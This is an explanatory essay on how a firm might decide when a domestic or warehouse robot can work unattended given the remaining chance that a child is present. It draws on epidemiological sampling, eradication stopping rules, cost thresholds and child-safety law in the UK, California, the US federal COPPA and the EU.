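Experts had estimated how much each factor raised the risk, because Switzerland had too few outbreaks to measure it. Blickenstorfer and colleagues checked the choice of factors against three farms that had outbreaks of the viral disease in 2009. All three had at least one risk factor, but this is weak support because about 60% of all Swiss cattle farms have at least one. One of the three had four, which is better evidence because few farms have so many. Even if the experts were completely wrong, the random sample would still provide 90% confidence.

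The robot firm would have even less data on which warehouses have children, so it has a good reason to keep a random sample too.

### When occupied sites cluster

The firm might save on travel by choosing 44 industrial estates at random and searching seven warehouses on each, which again makes 308. But warehouses on the same estate may share an operator and rules about bringing children to work. If a child is present in every warehouse on 1% of the estates and in none on the rest, all seven searches on an estate give the same result, so the firm has in effect sampled only 44 estates. Its confidence is then 1 − 0.99^44, or 36%, instead of 95%.

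Most clustering is less extreme. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a correction called the *design effect*:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

Here b is the number of sites searched in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how alike sites in the same cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other sites and 1 if they are identical. If b is 7 and ρ is 0.3, D is 2.8. The 308 warehouses then provide about as much evidence as 110 independent ones, and the confidence falls to roughly 66%. To get back to 95%, the firm would have to search about 860 warehouses on 124 estates.

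Searching the same estates more thoroughly would not solve the problem, because the firm may not have visited any estate with a child. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* reports simulated cattle surveys in which 5% of herds were infected. Typically, 5% of the surveys included no infected herd, and in those surveys even a perfect test of every animal in the chosen herds would have found no infection.

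If the firm instead draws its 308 warehouses at random from the full list of 10,000, clustering hardly affects the 95% figure. Travel costs more, but each search provides nearly independent evidence about the whole group.

### From the group to one site

A clean survey supports a claim only about the sites the firm could have chosen to search. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a study of a sheep and goat disease in Georgia and Armenia, left unsampled areas out of its calculations and limited its conclusions to the areas sampled. If operators who let staff bring children to work refuse to be searched, the survey provides no evidence about their warehouses.

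Even with full access, an occupancy rate below 1% across all warehouses does not mean that each warehouse has less than a 1% chance of being occupied. The remaining 99 occupied warehouses could all belong to one operator with 200 warehouses, and then about half of that operator's sites would have a child. If the assumptions in the tree are right, an overall rate of 1% means a 5.3% chance for a warehouse with living quarters.

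The firm also knows more about the warehouses it searched than about the rest. If 1% of all warehouses are occupied, five clean checks lower the chance that a searched warehouse is occupied to about 0.03%. The chance stays at about 1% for each of the 9,692 unsearched warehouses. The survey helps set the starting probability for an unsearched warehouse, but it doesn't replace a check there.

Homes differ from these warehouses because the firm already knows that many homes have small children. Meletis and colleagues make a similar distinction for livestock. Where a disease is probably absent, scenario trees can support a claim that a whole area is free of it. Where the disease is still common, the aim is to identify which herds are free of it, using each herd's own test results and risk factors. If 20% of homes have a small child, a survey of other homes cannot show that a particular home has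 none.

Confirming even one child's presence would also disprove any claim that the warehouses are free of children. If the firm finds a child in one of the 308 warehouses it searches, it can still estimate how common children are, but the upper 95% limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, or 160 warehouses. Removing the robot from that warehouse would not restore the original claim, because the discovery is also evidence about the warehouses the firm didn't search.

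## How low must the remaining probability be before autonomy is granted?

The limits in the earlier examples, such as 1% and 0.1%, were arbitrary. The acceptable chance that a child is present depends on how much the robot's work is worth to a household and how much harm the robot could do to a child.

### The break-even probability

Let B be the gain from a grant of autonomy when no vulnerable party is present, and H the cost of the grant when one is. Refusing the grant gains and costs nothing. If q is the remaining probability of presence, the expected gain is (1 − q)B and the expected cost is qH. The gain is larger when

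q < B/(B + H).

H is the cost of an injury multiplied by the chance that the robot causes one during the grant. Suppose four weeks of unattended chores are worth $200 to a household, and the robot has a 1% chance of seriously injuring a small child who is there throughout. If the firm values avoiding such an injury at $10 million, H is $100,000, or 500 times B.

The threshold is then 1/501, or about 0.2%, which means odds of 1 to 500. In the running example, six clean checks bring the odds to 1 to 256 and seven to 1 to 512, so the firm needs seven.

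At this threshold the firm only breaks even. If it makes seven checks in each of its 1,000 homes, it should expect to overlook a child in about 1.6 of them. The robots then produce a gain of 800B in the homes without a small child and an expected loss of 781B in the homes with one. That leaves only 19B, before the firm pays for the checks.

### When another check is worth its cost

If the firm would already grant autonomy, one more check changes the outcome only when it finds a child. That happens with probability qp, and it avoids a cost of H. A check that costs c is therefore worth making as long as

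qpH > c.

After seven clean checks, qpH is 0.00195 × 0.5 × 500B, or 0.49B. An eighth check is worth making even if it costs almost half as much as four weeks of chores are worth. The best stopping point depends on the cost of a check:

| Cost of one check | Clean checks before a grant | Net gain across 1,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of B | 16 | 785B |
| 1% of B | 13 | 680B |
| 5% of B | 11 | 291B |
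| 10% of B | No search and no grants | 0 |

With checks at 1% of B, a firm that stopped at seven would lose 41B.

The first check has no value on its own, because a clean result still leaves an 11% chance that a child is there, and the firm would still refuse. Only a long series of clean checks can lead to a grant, and the whole series costs more than it gains once each check costs more than about 8% of B. At 10% of B, as in the last row, the series is therefore not worth starting, even though an eighth check would be well worth its cost.

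Ecologists developed a similar stopping rule for weeds. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, call it "fanciful" to be sure that an invasive plant is gone, because surveyors can miss plants and seeds can survive in the soil. Managers had often declared success once the chance that the plant was still there fell to an arbitrary 1% or 5%. Regan and colleagues instead looked for the number of yearly surveys without a find that minimizes the *net expected cost*, which is the cost of the surveys plus the damage from stopping too soon weighted by the probability that the plant remains. A simple rule of thumb came close to the exact solution. Applying the model to bitterweed, they found that the managers of a real eradication programme had been cautious about when to stop.

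Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues, in *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, used the same approach for foxes on Phillip Island in Australia, where foxes had helped to reduce ten colonies of little penguins to one. Their figures correspond to

net expected cost = (d − 1)Cm + (1 − P)Cp,

where d is the number of years without a detection, Cm is the yearly cost of control and P is the probability that the foxes are gone. Cp is the cost of stopping too soon. Control cost AU$160,000 a year, and they set Cp at six times that, the price of repeating six years of work. The cheapest plan was to stop after three clean years, at a net expected cost of about AU$620,000. By then the probability that the foxes were gone would be only 0.69.

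Stopping with a 31% chance of failure follows from the cost ratio. When failure costs six times as much as a year of control, another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that foxes remain by at least a sixth, or 17 percentage points. If failure costs 100 times as much, one percentage point is enough, and the best plan can require up to nine clean years. The sixfold figure includes the cost of repeating the work but not the penguins that foxes would kill in the meantime. In the robot example, with checks at 1% of B, H is 50,000 times the cost of a check, so the firm keeps checking until the chance that a child is there is about 0.003%.

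The answer also depends on how quickly clean surveys lower the probability of presence. For bitterweed, Regan and colleagues had recommended stopping after three clean years. Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, returned to the same data and got 11 years. They calculated the probability of presence from the sighting record alone, without estimating how detectable the plant was. All three of their solution methods gave 11 years, so the difference comes from the model of presence, not from how they weighed the costs. *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* criticizes the early work for ignoring uncertainty and looks for stopping times that hold up despite it.

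The firm's figure of seven checks is just as sensitive to the assumed detection rate. If p, the chance that a check finds a child who is present, is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the firm needs ten clean checks to reach the threshold. If each check finds half of the children 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, the firm needs 40.

### Should anyone trade a child's safety for convenience?

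Setting the threshold means deciding how many household chores would outweigh an injury to a child. Many people would say that no number of clean kitchens can justify one maimed toddler. Taken literally, this principle makes H infinite and the threshold zero, so the firm could never grant autonomy, because no search brings the probability to zero. It would also keep delivery vans off residential streets, since they too bring convenience at a small risk to children, and few people accept that conclusion.

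A more moderate version of the objection sets a ceiling on the risk to any one child, however useful the robot is. In the example, a child who is present has a 1 in 128 chance of being missed by all seven checks and then a 1% chance of injury, or 1 in 12,800 overall. A ceiling of one in a million would require 14 checks. As with the detection rule, this number doesn't depend on how common children are, and it doesn't depend on B either. For severe injuries, a ceiling seems the better rule, and the firm would use the cost calculation only to decide whether to search beyond it. The ceiling is unnecessary for a robot that might at worst wake a sleeping baby.

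H is also very uncertain, since nobody has years of injury records for unattended home robots. But the number of checks needed grows slowly with H. The firm needs four clean checks if H is 50B, seven if it is 500B and 11 if it is 5,000B. If it considers the three values equally likely, it should use their average, 1,850B, which requires nine checks. Using the middle value would give too few, because the highest value accounts for most of the expected harm. Where checks are easy to run, the firm can plan for a high H. This doesn't help if the checks can never find some children, because extra checks then stop lowering the probability.

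The strongest remaining objection is that the household gets the chores done and the firm gets paid, while the child bears the risk and gets little in return. A parent who takes a child along on a drive to the shops also exposes the child to risk for the parent's own convenience, but knows that the child is in the car. The firm switches on the robot because it believes no child is there, so quite possibly nobody has weighed the risk on behalf of the child it overlooked.

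The threshold depends on whose gains the firm counts in B. If the firm's profit equals the household's gain and it counts both, the threshold doubles to 0.4% and six checks are enough. The firm should leave its profit out, because otherwise a more profitable robot would justify a less careful search. It could also promise to pay for any injury, whoever is at fault, which would give it a financial reason not to underestimate H. However, payment can't undo an injury, and the firm couldn't keep its promise if it went bankrupt.

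### When the threshold is out of reach

In some homes, the remaining probability that a child is present will never fall below 0.2%. If 5% of children are impossible to find, it can't fall below 1.2%. New arrivals are a larger obstacle. If 1% of empty homes gain a small child each week, the average chance that a child is present over a four-week grant is about 2%, even after a perfect search.

The firm can then reduce H instead of q, by allowing the robot to do less. These invented figures show how the requirement changes:

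| Permission | Gain | Cost if a child is there | Threshold | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chores, including cooking | B | 500B | 0.2% | 7 |
| No heat, blades or heavy loads | 0.8B | 40B | 2.0% | 4 |
| As above, and only while an adult supervises | 0.4B | 4B | 9.1% | 2 |
| Laundry in a locked utility room | 0.2B | 0.2B | 50% | 0 |

Even when a home meets the threshold for a permission, the firm should compare that permission with the next safest one before granting it. After seven clean checks, the robot that cooks has an expected net gain of 0.02B, compared with 0.72B for the robot that doesn't use heat, blades or heavy loads. Adding the dangerous chores gains another 0.2B if no child is there and loses another 460B if one is, so it makes sense only when the probability that a child is there is below 0.04%, which takes ten clean checks.

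The firm should also estimate supervision realistically. An adult who is at home but asleep will not stop the robot, so the third row applies only to hours when someone has agreed to watch. If the only child who visits is a grandchild who comes on Sundays, the firm could require supervision on Sundays and let the robot work alone on weekdays.

If the robot stays behind a locked door, the firm only has to check that nobody is in that room, and a single look is almost perfectly reliable. The firm can ignore the rest of the home as long as the lock holds and nobody props the door open.

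The firm could also design the robot as if a small child were always present, with slow movements, soft surfaces and nothing hot or sharp. Suppose this version keeps 70% of the benefit and does negligible harm. It can work in all 1,000 homes, including the 200 with a small child, and gains 700B. The more capable robot gains 680B with 13 checks per home, each reducing the benefit by 1% of B. The safer design is therefore slightly better, and it needs no search. If it kept only half of the benefit, it would gain 500B, and the more capable robot with checks would be better.

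### Who has to prove that children are absent?

A legal burden of proof settles what happens when nobody has good evidence. If the rule presumes that children are present, the deployer must protect them until it can show that there are none, but under a presumption of absence it need do nothing until someone finds a child.

Britain's Online Safety Act comes close to presuming that children are present. Under guidance from the regulator, Ofcom, updated on 24 April 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert, a provider first asks whether children can normally access its service. It may answer no only if it has strong age checks, which Ofcom calls "highly effective age assurance". If children can get in, the provider assesses how many use the service or are likely to be attracted to it. Ofcom expects most services without such age checks to be covered.

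In its 2024 consultation, Ofcom told providers who conclude that children are unlikely to use their service to be ready to demonstrate this with detailed evidence. If a provider uses strong age checks to keep children out of part of its service, Ofcom applies the children's safety duties only to the part they can still reach, much as a locked door limits where a robot firm has to search.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2022, applies to online services that people under 18 are likely to access. A business must either estimate the ages of child users "with a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" from its handling of data, or give every user the privacy protections meant for children. The required certainty therefore rises with the possible harm, as it does in the B/(B + H) rule. The penalty is up to $2,500 per child for negligent violations and $7,500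 for intentional ones.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has blocked parts of the Act in court. In March 2026, a federal appeals court lifted the injunction against the Act as a whole and against the age-estimation duty (Smith, 2026, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*). Under the court's reading, any one of the Act's six signs that children are likely to access a service is enough. One sign is a company's own research showing that children make up a significant part of its audience. The Act can therefore cover services not aimed at children, and the state's examples included the ride service Waymo.

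Other parts of the Act remain blocked, including, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the duty to assess risks to children before launch, restrictions on the use of children's data and a ban on manipulative design. The court considered phrases such as "best interests of children" too vague. Family courts apply that phrase to one child at a time, but a company would have to apply it in advance to children as a class. By NetChoice's count, five of the six provisions it challenged are still blocked, and the exception is the age-estimation duty.

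The surviving provisions could take effect on 2 April 2026, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) cautioned that California might not enforce them for some time, because it had agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the case. The appeals court ruled only on the preliminary injunction, so the courts could still strike down the Act.

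The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, as Congress passed it in 1998, comes closer to presuming absence. It covers services directed to children under 13, but other services have duties only if they have *actual knowledge* that they are collecting personal information from such a child. An actual-knowledge rule would give the robot firm a reason not to check. If it made no checks, it would know of no children and have no duties in any of its 1,000 homes, but if it checked each home once, it would find 100 children and have duties in 100 homes. Under a presumption of presence, the firm would start with duties in all 1,000 homes, and checking could only reduce that number.

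These British and American laws concern children who use a service, so they fit a chatbot better than a robot. A two-year-old who walks into a robot's path isn't using a service. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also covers people who don't use the system. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to consider whether a system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Article 27 requires some deployers to identify the groups that a high-risk system is likely to affect. This requirement mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance, so a firm that sells home robots would usually fall outside it. Neither article sets a probability below which a deployer may treat children as absent.

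### What searching costs the people searched

Each check also intrudes on the people in the home. If the firm reviews up to 13 hours of footage from each home, stopping when it finds a child, it watches about 10,800 hours in total, about 96% of it from homes without a small child. If the intrusion harms residents by 4% of B per check, in addition to the firm's expense of 1%, the best number of checks falls to 11 and the total gain falls from 680B to 291B. The robot designed as if a child were always present then looks much better, because it provides a gain of 700B without anyone reviewing footage.

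Searching can also harm the children it is meant to protect. Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026), in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, call this the *protection paradox*. A journalist had asked one of them to count the children in families' money-making YouTube videos, in support of stricter regulation. This would have required software to detect the children's faces, infer their emotions and track them from video to video, and the resulting dataset would have exposed them in a new way. The researchers accept that regulators often demand such evidence, but argue that not collecting the data is sometimes the better choice.

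Stored evidence can leak. Masnick (2026), a long-standing critic of online age checks, reports that a breach at an identity-verification company exposed 153 million scans of driving licences. The breach shows the risk of keeping scans, but it doesn't prove his conclusion that no form of age verification is safe, since a company can't leak scans it never kept. Footage from inside a home could be more sensitive than a licence.

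The robot firm needs to keep only the result of each check and details such as its time and method. The robot could process footage on board, send the result and delete the footage, but nobody could then review an alarm to see whether a cartoon caused it. The firm could instead delete footage immediately unless it triggered an alarm, and keep those clips for a few days.

Consent is difficult because the owner can't give it for everyone. A lodger, a cleaner or a visiting friend may appear in the footage without having agreed, and a small child can't agree. Consent also means less if a household loses its robot by refusing. The firm should tell everyone who regularly spends time in the home what it records. It should let a household decline the search and still have the version designed for children, but it should never treat a refusal as a passed check.

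Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes checking the age of every chatbot user. The paper, published by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, proposes a "trustworthy child flag" that parents could set once on a child's device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content when it is set. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbots would not have to collect more personal data. But the flag is only another declaration. Some parents will not set it, and a child who borrows a parent's phone will appear to be an adult.

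To reach the 0.2% threshold, the firm needs five clean checks where 5% of homes have a small child and ten where 60% do. A childless couple in a family neighbourhood would therefore face twice as much surveillance as they would in a block of retirement flats. They would also be more likely to lose the robot by mistake, because each extra check could raise a false alarm. Making ten checks everywhere would even out the surveillance, but the retirement flats would then get five more than the threshold requires.

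Even a perfect search disadvantages families, because it correctly denies them the robot. Parents of small children may need help with chores more than most people. Ambrose similarly argues that bans and broad restrictions on chatbots cut children off from useful tools. The B/(B + H) rule leaves out this loss because it treats a refusal as harmless. If the firm can offer families a safer robot instead of none, parents have less reason to hide a child from the search.
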